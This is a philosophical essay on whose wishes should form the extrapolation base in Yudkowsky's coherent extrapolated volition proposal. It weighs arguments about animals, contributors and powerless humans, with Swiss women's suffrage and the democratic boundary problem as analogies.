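# Would agreement among idealized humans settle who counts in an extrapolation base?

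## Extrapolated volition and the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate

A being's extrapolated volition is what it would want if it were better informed, had reasoned further and knew itself better. Similar ideas appear in older moral philosophy, such as theories that explain "right" by the judgements of an imagined observer who knows all the facts and favours nobody. Since the early 2000s, extrapolated volition has also been discussed as a possible goal for AI far more capable than people. People may be mistaken about morality and about what they want, so giving such a machine a fixed list of their current values could preserve those errors. Some researchers have proposed that the machine should instead work out what people would want under better conditions, and act on that.

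The designers of a machine that extrapolates wishes have to decide whose wishes to include before it can start. People disagree about whether to include animals, the dead, people not yet born and minds that run on computers. But if everybody's wishes would be the same after enough knowledge and reflection, the designers' choice might seem not to matter.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explains volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Fred wanted the box containing the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed it was that one. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. He will be disappointed with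 box A and wish he had chosen differently. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B.

A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide what to do about it. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

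People extrapolate each other's wishes every day and hardly notice. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the same idea, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, you find only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. Fred's case is also easy, because the Fred who knows about box B is almost the same man as the Fred who doesn't. Extrapolation is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to program a superintelligent AI. He would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different courses of education would produce different Freds, who would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*. He uses *muddle* for wishes that contradict themselves, and *distance*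 for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Still, even today's Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, so some of his present wishes are relevant to the question even though he cannot yet answer it.

### The 2004 proposal

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions share. He meant it as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that could replace itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated volition preferred, whether that was a different procedure, a constitution, or no such AI at all. He defines CEV in a short formula that he calls poetic, then explains it clause by clause.

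The case of the boxes illustrates "knew more". The AI replaces false beliefs with true ones in a model of a person and sees what the modeled person chooses. "Thought faster" applies to reasoning, as when someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends this phrase to cover thinking smarter as well as longer, but warns that the less the present person understands the result, the greater the distance between the two. Another clause concerns people's wishes about their own character. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

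The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings in other people. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict how people would develop by living and arguing with one another, not the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He hopes that some of these social forces make people nicer. The AI would therefore have to model a population maturing together. The choice of members might then matter in two ways. Their wishes go into the final combination, and if they also mature in one another's company, a different membership could change the person Fred would become.

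Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement on the other side. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. As a caution, he would have the AI require less agreement to prevent a narrowly described outcome than to steer everyone into one. Where wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave things alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent that outcome and leave the choice of toppings to them.

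These weightings should not be read as an exact voting rule. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky says they might or might not belong in the first procedure, because an ongoing need for compromise could make it too hard to move to better rules. Elsewhere he speaks loosely of what "the majority" of extrapolated volitions would decide.

### The extrapolation base

The *extrapolation base*, or "the base", is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky's base is all humans alive at the time. He argues that this choice is fair and avoids giving people a reason to fight.

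In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the base as a setting that the proposal leaves open, and points out that answering "everybody" raises more questions. He asks whether "everybody" includes embryos and fetuses, brain-dead people, and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state. He also asks whether each half of the brain gets its own weight in patients whose brain halves have been disconnected, and whether that weight is the same as an ordinary whole brain's. He then asks about people who have died, people who will be born later, higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds, and extraterrestrials.

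These groups differ enormously in size. Bostrom suggests that the treatment of fetuses and similar borderline cases may make little difference to the result, because there are few of them compared with adults. That argument doesn't work for most of the other groups. The dead outnumber the living many times over, and Yudkowsky speaks of future lives in the trillions, quadrillions or octillions. Animals already far outnumber people, and anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind as often as they liked. If the members of any of these groups wanted something different from what living humans want, and had equal weight, they could outweigh everyone else. Disputes about the base therefore matter most when they concern the dead, future people, animals and digital minds.

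A *stipulation* is a decision that the designers make, before running any extrapolation, about who is in the base. They have to make one, because an extrapolation with nobody in it has no output. Yudkowsky concedes that his own choice is a stipulation: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Designers can still keep their stipulation small or let the first result overrule it.

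### Having a say and being an object of concern

A being *has a say* when it is in the base, so its own volition helps determine the result. It is an *object of concern* when its interests count because those in the base care about them. Infants in a democracy are objects of concern without having a say. They can't vote, but they get vaccines and schools because voters care what happens to them.

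Leaving a being out of the base therefore does not amount to ignoring it. Bostrom notes that if the living adults in a base would on reflection want to extend moral consideration to other beings, the outcome will reflect that. The rules of coherence may also protect beings outside the base. Arbital's example is a small number of people who strongly object to hurting animals. Most of humanity would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so the strong objection of a few should be enough to stop it, and the animals would be safe without being in the base. Bostrom is less confident, because if the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, an ungenerous minority might be able to block protection for animals or digital minds. He thinks the result could be "morally rotten". The two expectations differ over what counts as the default. A strong minority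 can protect animals if the question is whether to permit harm, but it can also block positive steps on their behalf if the question is whether to take them.

A being can also have a say without getting what others think is good for it. Yudkowsky considers a scheme that would extrapolate each individual separately and give each one its own wish. He suspects that a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become an adult human. That plan comes from its genes and parents. An AI that followed only the infant's volition might turn it into something its parents would regard as a catastrophe, though he allows that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with that.

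Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, makes a very similar distinction in a debate about justice. She criticizes the social contract tradition, above all John Rawls's theory, on which principles are just if suitably placed parties would choose them under fair conditions. She argues that such theories conflate two questions, "Who frames the principles?" and "For whom are the principles framed?" Rawls's parties choose principles for themselves, and he pictures them as rough equals with abilities in the normal range, so anyone who could not take part in the bargain is also excluded from the group for whom they choose. Rawls put off the claims of people with severe mental disabilities to a later, legislative stage, and held that humans owe animals compassion but not justice. Nussbaum sees no reason why the two questions must have the same answer, since people can frame principles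 for creatures that could never join in the framing. She kept the argument in *Frontiers of Justice*, the 2006 book that grew out of these lectures, and Walker (2008), in *Review of Frontiers of Justice*, notes that it is one of her main charges against contract theories.

In CEV, the framers are the beings with a say, and the beings for whom they frame include any they care about. Limiting the base to living humans therefore need not repeat the mistake Nussbaum finds in Rawls, because those humans may care about beings outside it. But Nussbaum also wants animals to have entitlements in their own right and to be "not just objects of compassion", whereas a being outside the base gets only what the wishes of those inside happen to provide. She mentions another disadvantage of not taking part: animals cannot revise the principles later if these prove inadequate. Her distinction shows that a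 being without a say may still have protection, but leaves open whether such protection is as good as a say.

### Two kinds of neutrality

Designers may hope to choose an extrapolation base neutrally, without taking sides on who counts. Yudkowsky wants something like this when he writes that the programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. But "neutral" could mean two things.

A choice of base is *neutral in effect* when every rival base would give the same result. If Anna and Ben want to see the same film, it makes no difference which of them picks. A choice of base is *neutral in justification* when the reason for it does not assume one side's answer to who counts. If a coin toss decides who picks, nobody has assumed that Anna's taste matters more than Ben's. Each kind of neutrality can hold without the other. If Anna picks because she thinks Ben's wishes don't matter, but he would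 have picked the same film, the choice is neutral only in effect, and Ben can still object to her reason. If they want different films and Anna wins the coin toss, the choice is neutral only in justification, because Ben has no objection to the reason but doesn't get the film he wanted.

*Human convergence* is the hypothesis that all idealized humans would rank possible futures in the same way. It is far stronger than the coherence that CEV relies on, which can hold on one question (paperclips) and fail on another (pizza). (In Yudkowsky's formula, "the extrapolation converges" has a different meaning, that humanity's future wishes are predictable.) CEV does not depend on human convergence, and Arbital calls it unlikely that every human even embodies the same implicit moral questions. But if human convergence were true, would it still matter who was in the base?

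If all idealized humans agreed, extrapolating any one human's volition would give the same result as extrapolating any other's. Someone would still have to choose a group before looking for agreement within it, and the reason for that choice may be a bad one even if the result is the same. The supposed agreement is also only among humans. It might include the dead and people not yet born, since they are human, but we could not infer from it what an idealized cow or computer program would want.

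## The proposal to include all living humans and let them decide about everyone else

In Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, on Arbital, the base is still the humans who exist at the time, and their extrapolated volitions determine how to treat everyone else. If people would on reflection want cows to have a say, the AI will give cows a say, so Yudkowsky thinks the designers do not need to know what an idealized cow would want. The designers stipulate only the initial base, which humanity can then change.

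Some people ask why he doesn't choose a larger base, such as all humans past and present, all mammals, or all intelligent life in the universe. Others ask why he doesn't choose a smaller one, limited to people who contributed to building the AI. They suspect that his reasons for rejecting the larger bases also support the smaller one, and he partly agrees.

### Three replies to "Why not include mammals?"

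Yudkowsky's first reply, which I will call the *correction argument*, is that we could be wrong to think that mammals matter much morally. If the designers mistakenly include mammals in the base, they may make that mistake permanent, whereas extrapolation can correct the mistake of leaving them out. If we ought to care about mammals, and even to let their wishes help decide the Earth's future, then almost all of us would come to think so after enough reflection, and the AI would act accordingly. If we would not, then in his words "it wasn't right", and nobody had a good reason to include mammals unconditionally.

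His next reply, the *strange-wishes argument*, is that you can care about an animal's welfare without wanting its extrapolated volition to help run the world, because that volition might be very strange. In his example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals, who suffer.

The last is the *boundary argument*. Perhaps some people would not care about animals even after extrapolation. To avoid a fight over who rules the world, the designers give each living person a share of influence, and anyone who wants to protect animals can use part of their share to do so. Suppose Anna cares about animals and Ben doesn't. Anna would like the designers to guarantee the animals' protection from the start, so that she can keep her influence for other things. Yudkowsky thinks the designers have no particular reason to listen to her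 rather than to Ben. A strong minority can already protect animals when nobody else minds much, so he thinks the dispute is only over whether Anna should have to use some of her influence when most people oppose her.

He gives much the same replies about intelligent life elsewhere in the universe: its wishes might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's, humanity can include it later if that is a good idea, and it isn't here to protest.

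### What the correction argument assumes

The correction argument is the argument that agreement makes the dispute moot. It has four steps:

1. If animals ought to be in the base, idealized humans would decide to include them.
2. If idealized humans would decide to include them, an AI that starts with only humans in the base will include them.
3. So if animals ought to be in the base, the designers lose nothing by leaving them out at the start.
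4. If idealized humans would not decide to include them, animals ought not to be in the base, and the designers were right to leave them out.

Step 4 follows from step 1, so the argument depends mainly on step 1. Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means makes step 1 look true almost by definition. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, when we ask what is right, we are asking for the result of extrapolating our own decision-making.

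But "our own" decision-making could mean each speaker's or everybody's. Arbital's account of CEV identifies rightness, for any given speaker, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. So when Anna asks whether it is right to include animals, she is asking what idealized Anna would say. Step 1, however, is about what nearly everybody would say once idealized. If idealized Anna would include animals but most other idealized people would not, doing so is right in Anna's sense of the word, but the AI still won't include them.

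If idealized humans converged, this gap would close, because idealized Anna would agree with everyone else. But Yudkowsky can't assume convergence here, because his boundary argument starts from the possibility that Anna would care about animals after extrapolation and other people would not.

Suppose human convergence is true anyway. Yudkowsky can then tell Anna that she would drop her objection if she knew more. This is a good reply if Anna accepts her better-informed self as the authority, since it would be odd for her to insist on a policy she expects to reject on reflection. But she may reject that authority because she thinks that what people owe a pig depends partly on how things are for the pig. She may also think that human reflection could leave a bias towards humans in place, so that idealized humans could all agree and still be wrong.

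I think Anna has nothing better to go on than human moral judgement. Her concern for the pig is itself such a judgement, and presumably she would want to make it with more knowledge. But this only shows that people have to begin from human judgement, not that whatever idealized humans conclude about pigs is right because they conclude it. The correction argument depends on that stronger claim, which Anna disputes. So a humans-only base that rests on this argument is not neutral in justification, even if all idealized humans agree.

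Wrongly excluding animals could also be as permanent as wrongly including them, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that including them is the riskier mistake. Humans will correct a wrongful exclusion only if doing so is part of their extrapolated volitions, and it won't be if idealized humans share the mistake. Yudkowsky is probably right, though, that a base full of animals would be less likely to vote the animals out than a humans-only base would be to let them in.

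In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret wants the base to include all sentient beings and thinks uncertainty about which beings can suffer favours including animals. If there is a non-negligible chance that a being can suffer, acting as if it can't risks harming it. That alone seems to me a reason to care about the being, but not to give it a say. Moret argues that it needs a say because idealized humans might not care enough about nonhumans to protect them. Yudkowsky and Moret therefore disagree partly about whether idealized humans would protect nonhumans, which nobody can test before running the extrapolation.

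The strange-wishes argument makes it harder to call the dispute moot. If animals in the base could outvote us and become emperors, the choice of base affects the outcome. Moret similarly argues that if it is important to keep some beings out, this is presumably because including them would change what the AI does, so we can't expect the AI to give their interests the same weight either way. Yudkowsky could consistently hold that humans alone would get the right result and that including animals would spoil it, but he would then be taking a side in the dispute about who counts.

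### Why not extrapolate only the contributors?

Yudkowsky admits that the correction argument and the strange-wishes argument alone would equally justify a base limited to the project's contributors. In his example, Grace is building the AI and Fred is funding her. They might be wrong, by their own standards, to think that everyone should have a say. If they are right, their extrapolated volitions can add everyone else to the base. They can also care about other people's welfare without wanting to be bound by those people's extrapolated volitions, which might contain "some spectacular horror". Grace could even use the same reasoning to leave out Fred.

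If all humans' idealized wishes converged, extrapolating only Fred and Grace would give the same result as extrapolating everyone, but I doubt that this would satisfy the other eight billion people. They couldn't check beforehand that everyone's idealized wishes agree, so Fred and Grace would be asking them to stake their future on it. Arbital describes people who extrapolate only their friends as being "jerks to everyone else", which seems a fair complaint about Fred and Grace's choice, even if things turn out well.

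Yudkowsky does give contributors a smaller role, because he worries about what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 percent of humanity, even after a sound extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The horrified minority includes Fred, Grace, and Evelyn, who has merely decided not to oppose the project. Yudkowsky thinks these three would have no reason to defer to this result. It would not be "ideally righter" from their own perspective, and it would be unfair to the artificial people. The artificial people are outside the base, so he is letting concern for outsiders count against the verdict of those inside.

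Under his remedy, the AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions would choose. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and these extrapolated contributors may only accept the first result or reject it as too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote on this second result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

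Yudkowsky thinks people can hardly complain if the AI discards their selfish part, since that part would have done the same to others. He calls this "poetic justice".

But a veto of this kind would also deal with strange wishes. The designers could try a base that includes animals, let the contributors reject the result if the animals chose to be emperors, and only then fall back on a humans-only base. Including animals at the first stage would not make a mistake permanent. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself and answers it by returning to the boundary argument. So that argument has to explain both why people outside the project are in the base and why animals are not.

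### A coalition of those who have to cooperate

The boundary argument relies on a *Schelling point*, or focal point, which is an option that people can settle on without consulting one another because each expects the others to pick it. If two friends lose each other in a railway station, for example, they may both go to the big clock. Yudkowsky thinks that giving every living person a say is a natural Schelling point. It includes everyone who might sponsor the project, let it go ahead, or get angry at people who seemed to be taking over the world unfairly, and it leaves out nonhuman mammals, which will do none of these things.

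Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's. To win over Carol and Dennis, she has to persuade them that her idealized wishes would be closer to theirs than Bob's would. But if Carol and Dennis care about that, they may as well ask for a base that includes everybody. Yudkowsky compares this to a disagreement between two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, and both would object to a compromise figure, but they might both accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. He notes that such agreement is easier to get while nobody knows the answer.

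This is an agreement about a procedure, made by people as they are now. It doesn't guarantee that their idealized selves would converge, nor does it follow from such convergence. People most need a fair procedure when they expect their idealized selves to disagree. If Carol knew that she and Alice would want the same things after extrapolation, she would lose nothing by letting Alice be the whole base. The boundary argument therefore offers a way to handle disagreement about the future, while the correction argument works only if there is little disagreement.

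Someone can defend a humans-only base on these grounds without thinking that animals matter less than people. The base is a coalition of those who have to cooperate if the project is to go ahead peacefully. Like the list of governments that sign a treaty to protect whales, it doesn't rank moral worth. Animals can still be objects of concern, and Anna can use her share to help them. This seems to me a much better defence than the correction argument, because Anna can accept it without agreeing that human reflection settles what is right. Moret concedes that, where some decision-makers strongly prefer a humans-only base, a push to include all sentient beings might provoke a backlash and leave nonhumans worse off.

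Still, a coalition like this gives a say only to those with power, and Anna may reject that too. Moret argues that all sentient beings the AI could affect have a democratic claim to have their interests represented, and that this claim holds even if the people in charge don't care about it. If the defender replies that a coalition is only a way to avoid a fight, then the argument shows at most that leaving animals out is prudent, and it could still be unjust to them.

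### Other boundaries people might propose

A commenter on the Arbital page doesn't think that equal shares for everyone alive is a strong Schelling point, or that any of the alternatives they list is one. One person might want to give equal weight to every creature that the AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might want weight to depend on current influence in the world. Someone old-fashioned might want to include all humans who have ever lived, and someone with many children might want to include future generations.

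The commenter also doubts that equal shares would prevent conflict. The obvious way to prevent it is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to fight the project. Equal shares would drastically reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, who are unusually well placed to cause trouble. The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk. The dictator could divide everything equally among living people or leave everyone with what they have, but people would justifiably object to either choice.

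The commenter thinks that if AI makes everyone rich enough, people who just want happy, normal lives may stop caring about their exact share. But many people also have wishes about the rest of the world, and these compete for resources however rich everyone is. If Anna wants a planet to stay empty and Ben wants it full of people, they can't both have their way.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay that argues for a smaller base, agrees that all of humankind is a Schelling point and that a base of only the programming team would seem too arbitrary to gather support. But it suggests Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, as another group that people could rally around. One commenter replies that Nobel Prize winners differ from other people mostly in being cleverer, and CEV already extrapolates what people would want if they were cleverer.

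The essay also quotes an objection from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. He wrote that programmers who look for leaders by their own criteria of wisdom and kindness are "taking over the world by proxy", and that nobody would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do that. The essay doesn't treat this as a problem, and judges that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel Prize winners would be better. But al-Qaeda's programmers would trust their own judgement just as readily. I think this favours equal shares, because people who distrust one another's judgement need a rule that doesn't depend on it.

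Equal shares are also simple and familiar. Many countries already give each adult citizen one vote, and people who agree to count everyone alive once don't have to work out how to measure influence or which animals a machine could extrapolate. They might well prefer an imperfect rule to a race for control that could ruin everybody. But this is only a reason to agree on some rule, and a few governments and companies might more easily agree on shares that favour themselves. The comment on Arbital seems right that a concern for peace alone doesn't lead to equal shares.

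### Living people who have no power

The coalition defence has a further difficulty, because Yudkowsky's base includes people who couldn't obstruct anything, such as very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death) whom future technology could revive. They can't sponsor the project or object to it any more than a cow can. Moret argues that if leaving them out because they are powerless would be unfair and "jerkish", so would leaving out sentient animals.

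Yudkowsky gives four reasons on Arbital for including powerless people:

- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems intuitively much more jerkish than ignoring those of powerless dead people.
- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the designers left them out.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

The intuition about jerkishness distinguishes the living from the dead, whom Yudkowsky leaves out, but not a living baby from a living calf. The calf may also be present in the future. So if these two reasons are good, they also support including at least some animals.

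The point about relatives fits the idea of a coalition better, because relatives can cause trouble. It works well for babies but badly for an uncontacted tribe, whose members' relatives have mostly never heard of AI either. And if a parent's feelings are enough to get a baby into the base, it isn't obvious why a devoted owner's feelings shouldn't do the same for a dog.

The remaining argument for the proposal is its simplicity. Moret objects that simplicity doesn't make a base morally better, since it would be simpler still to extrapolate one person, or nobody. This is true, but I don't think it quite answers Yudkowsky's point that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. A base of one person is very simple, but almost everyone would fight it. "All living humans" is easier to defend than "all living humans who could make trouble for the project", because the second invites argument about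 who qualifies and implies that people are safe only while they are dangerous.

I think the best version of the coalition defence is that babies and uncontacted tribes are in the base because people with power would be outraged if the designers left them out. Far fewer people would be outraged if cows were left out. This defence is consistent and explains the boundary Yudkowsky draws, but it makes that boundary depend on what powerful people today happen to find outrageous, before any extrapolation has improved their views. Moret points out that if people had made this decision long ago based on what was socially acceptable, they would have excluded many powerless humans.

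On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligent AI. He says an AI given their own values would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, so they would have done better to have it work out what they would want if they knew more. But they would also have had to choose whom to include in the base. A simple choice would have been everyone who took part in Athenian politics, which meant the adult male citizens. Slaves would then have had a say only if the idealized citizens wanted to give them one.

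## Deciding who decides: the Swiss votes on women's suffrage

For over a century, Switzerland had something very like a base of male citizens who can admit other people later, although its members were not idealized. Swiss men had to decide whether women should vote, and in a few places women also got a chance to say what they wanted.

### How Swiss men voted

The federal constitution of 1848 gave men the vote and did not mention women. Its drafters discussed the unequal treatment of Jews but not the exclusion of women, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Die Frauen und das Schweizer Parlament* (2025), a history from the Swiss parliament's library. Jews, foreigners, people under twenty and some of the poor had no federal vote either, so the electorate was just under 20 percent of the population. Yet seats in the lower house were based on the whole population, so women counted toward the number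 of seats their canton (state) held even though they could not vote on who filled them.

Amending the Swiss constitution requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, as Studer (2003) explains in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*. Only men could vote in federal elections, so an amendment to give women the federal vote needed men's support. Men first voted on such an amendment on 1 February 1959, and 66.9 percent of them rejected it, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). Only the cantons of Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud had majorities in favour. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, 5 percent of the men voted yes.

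Opponents argued that women did not want the vote, and a women's committee campaigned against suffrage. Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, reports that some opponents also worried that women would outnumber men. Supporters cited women's majority in the population as a reason for change.

A few places had already asked women whether they wanted the vote. In 1952 a committee in Geneva organized a consultative poll, and 85 percent of the women who took part said yes. When Geneva's men voted on suffrage in the canton the following year, only 43 percent were in favour. In the canton of Basel-Stadt in 1954, 73 percent of the women who took part wanted the vote, but only 45 percent of the men agreed.

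On 7 February 1971 Swiss men voted again on women's suffrage at the federal level, and this time 65.7 percent voted yes. The Bundesrat, Switzerland's federal government, reported 621,109 votes in favour and 323,882 against.

The 1971 amendment still let each canton decide who could vote in its own affairs. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, men voted on these affairs at the Landsgemeinde, an assembly of voters in the public square. They refused to admit women in 1973, 1982 and April 1990, according to Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote* (2015). Women and men from the canton then went to the Federal Supreme Court, which ruled on 27 November 1990 that the word "citizens" in the cantonal constitution had to include women.

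In the 1950s, the same court had turned away 1,414 women who tried to register as voters. It held that the constitution's framers had clearly meant men, and that any change was up to the legislature. *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*, on legalanthology.ch, explains that by 1990 the judges could rely on a clause on equal rights for men and women, added to the federal constitution in 1981.

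So a wider group overruled the men of Innerrhoden, but somebody had to decide who belonged to that group too. The voters who adopted the equality clause in 1981 included women, who could vote because men had admitted them in 1971. The men could admit them because the drafters of 1848 had given men the vote. In the parliamentary debates before the first referendum, a speaker said that the existing sovereign, meaning the adult men, had to decide whether to go on ruling alone or to share power with the adult women.

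In 1951 Peter von Roten, a member of the lower house, proposed giving women the vote by ordinary law to avoid a referendum among men. He argued that the French Revolution would never have ended feudal privileges if anyone had asked the people who enjoyed them. The house rejected his motion by 114 votes to 8. But only men sat in the house, so his plan would still have left the decision to men, though to fewer of them.

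### What designers have to settle first

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same structure in proposals, including CEV, for AI that follows a group's views. He thinks the designers of such an AI must make three kinds of decisions. *Standing* is whose views count, which in CEV means who is in the base. *Measurement* is how to find out what those views are, and *aggregation* is how to combine them.

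His example of the difficulty with measurement is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car could watch how she drives or ask her how she thinks she should drive. The two methods would give opposite answers, and either could be taken as her true view. Working out what she would want on reflection doesn't remove the need to choose, because the designers must still decide how long she reflects and whether she does it alone or with others.

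Aggregation can go wrong even when everybody's views are perfectly clear. Suppose three friends are choosing between pizza, curry and noodles:

- Xavier likes pizza best, then curry, then noodles.
- Yasmin likes curry best, then noodles, then pizza.
- Zoe likes noodles best, then pizza, then curry.

Two of the three friends prefer pizza to curry, two prefer curry to noodles, and two prefer noodles to pizza. Whatever they order, a majority would rather have something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century theorist who described it. The friends can avoid it by also counting how strongly each of them feels, but then they need a way to compare Zoe's love of noodles with Xavier's love of pizza.

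Baum argues that designers can't avoid these decisions by telling the AI to "figure it out". A group can reconsider who belongs to it or how it votes, but only by using the rules it already has. He calls this the issue of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and his example is women's suffrage, since women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

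If humans converged, it would be easy to aggregate their preferences in a humans-only base, just as friends who all want pizza don't need a clever voting rule. Designers would still have to decide first who counts and how to measure their preferences.

Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since he concedes that his own base is a stipulation. Baum's argument shows that designers must choose a starting point, but not that their choice has a lasting effect. That would depend on what the people in the base then decided.

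Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) take the argument further in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They note that people often try to get around disagreement about the right moral theory by proposing that a machine do what people collectively want. They argue that this "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to a place where they are harder to see.

One of their examples is a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The picture is an important record of the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, who is now a woman with an interest in her privacy. If the designers poll people instead of weighing these things themselves, they have to choose whether to poll the platform's users, the general public or parents, and whether the woman in the picture should get more weight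 than a stranger. If they expect parents and historians to disagree, they can't choose whom to poll without affecting the answer.

Turning a moral choice into a question of who decides can still be useful. People who will never agree about the photograph might agree to give every adult one vote on it. Similarly, rivals might accept all living humans as the base without a fight. But they would have agreed only on who decides, and anyone they left out could still ask why they were excluded.

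### Should everyone affected have a say?

Political theorists call this the boundary problem, the question of who should be able to take part in which decisions. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A Unionist might accept a referendum in Northern Ireland or in the whole United Kingdom as the democratic way to settle the territory's future. An Irish nationalist would think those borders arbitrary and might want the whole island to vote. Both could be devoted democrats, but a vote can't settle their dispute because they disagree about who should be included in it.

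The democratic theorist Robert Dahl complained that the great political philosophers had almost entirely neglected this problem. Arrhenius notes in a later paper that Robert Goodin calls it the problem of "constituting the demos", the demos being the people who govern themselves. Frederick Whelan thinks it reveals a limit of democracy. Democracy is a method for making group decisions, so the group has to exist first.

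Arrhenius thinks democrats do have an answer, the *all-affected principle*, which says that the people whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have some influence over it. Suppose the United States government wants to test a nuclear weapon. The fallout will harm Americans if the test is in Nevada, but the wind will carry it into Mexico if the test is near the southern border. The government holds a referendum among its citizens, who choose the border. Something has clearly gone wrong, because the people in Mexico who will get the fallout had no vote, even though every American did.

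Whelan objects that the principle is impractical, because it would require a different electorate for every decision, and that it seems to lead to an infinite regress. Before the affected people can vote, somebody has to decide who they are. If that decision should be democratic too, the people it affects should make it, and somebody has to decide who *they* are, and so on.

Arrhenius answers the practical objection by treating the principle as an ideal. Nobody could hold a separate election for every decision, but we can still use the ideal to judge one arrangement better than another. He answers the regress by arguing that people can find out who is affected without a vote, if they have a theory of what people's interests are and an analysis of how each option would affect them. He compares this with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize well-being. No utilitarian thinks we should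 discover what well-being is by asking which definition would maximize it. Arrhenius adds that even if every enlargement did need a vote, the regress would stop "when everybody is included".

This seems a good answer to the regress. Designers who accept the principle can ask whom their AI would affect without holding a vote first. But they would still be stipulating who counts, and relying on a moral principle to do it. Other democrats prefer other principles. Ludvig Beckman has suggested to Arrhenius that the people bound by the laws should make them. Arrhenius objects that this would exclude the Danes from decisions about a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen.

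Some theorists value democracy because many voters together are likely to find the right answer. Arrhenius points out that these theorists have a reason to include people who are good at finding right answers, even if the decision doesn't affect those people. Swiss opponents of women's suffrage used a version of this idea in 1959. They said that voting directly on particular issues took special political abilities, and implied that women lacked them. They were wrong about women, but someone who rejects their view can still think that a voter needs *some* ability to judge the question. That person might accept that an AI's choices affect a pig and still deny that the pig should have a say in them.

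The all-affected principle is so convincing in the nuclear case partly because nobody doubts that Mexicans count, and the only mistake was to ignore them. With pigs, or with people who have died, people dispute whether they have interests of the relevant kind and whether such interests are enough for a say. The end of the regress raises the same difficulty, since "everybody" might mean every adult, every human or everything that can suffer. Designers could have a good reason to apply the principle to all sentient beings, but their choice would not be neutral in justification, because it would rest on a view about who counts.

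### Bases that approve of themselves

Perhaps designers could choose a provisional base and then ask the people in it whether, on reflection, they approve of it as it stands. If they did, that might seem to justify the choice.

Suppose a block of flats has five owners and seven tenants. Four of the owners think that only owners should vote at residents' meetings, while the fifth owner and all the tenants think that everyone should. If only the owners vote on this question, they restrict voting to owners by 4 votes to 1, but if all the residents vote, they include everyone by 8 votes to 4. Each group approves of itself as the electorate, so we can't use that approval to decide which group should have been voting.

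Choosing the group with the higher approval wouldn't help, because a smaller group is easier to fill with people who approve of its limits. The owners-only meeting has the support of 80 percent of its members, while the wider meeting has only 67 percent. A meeting of one owner who wanted to decide alone would have 100 percent.

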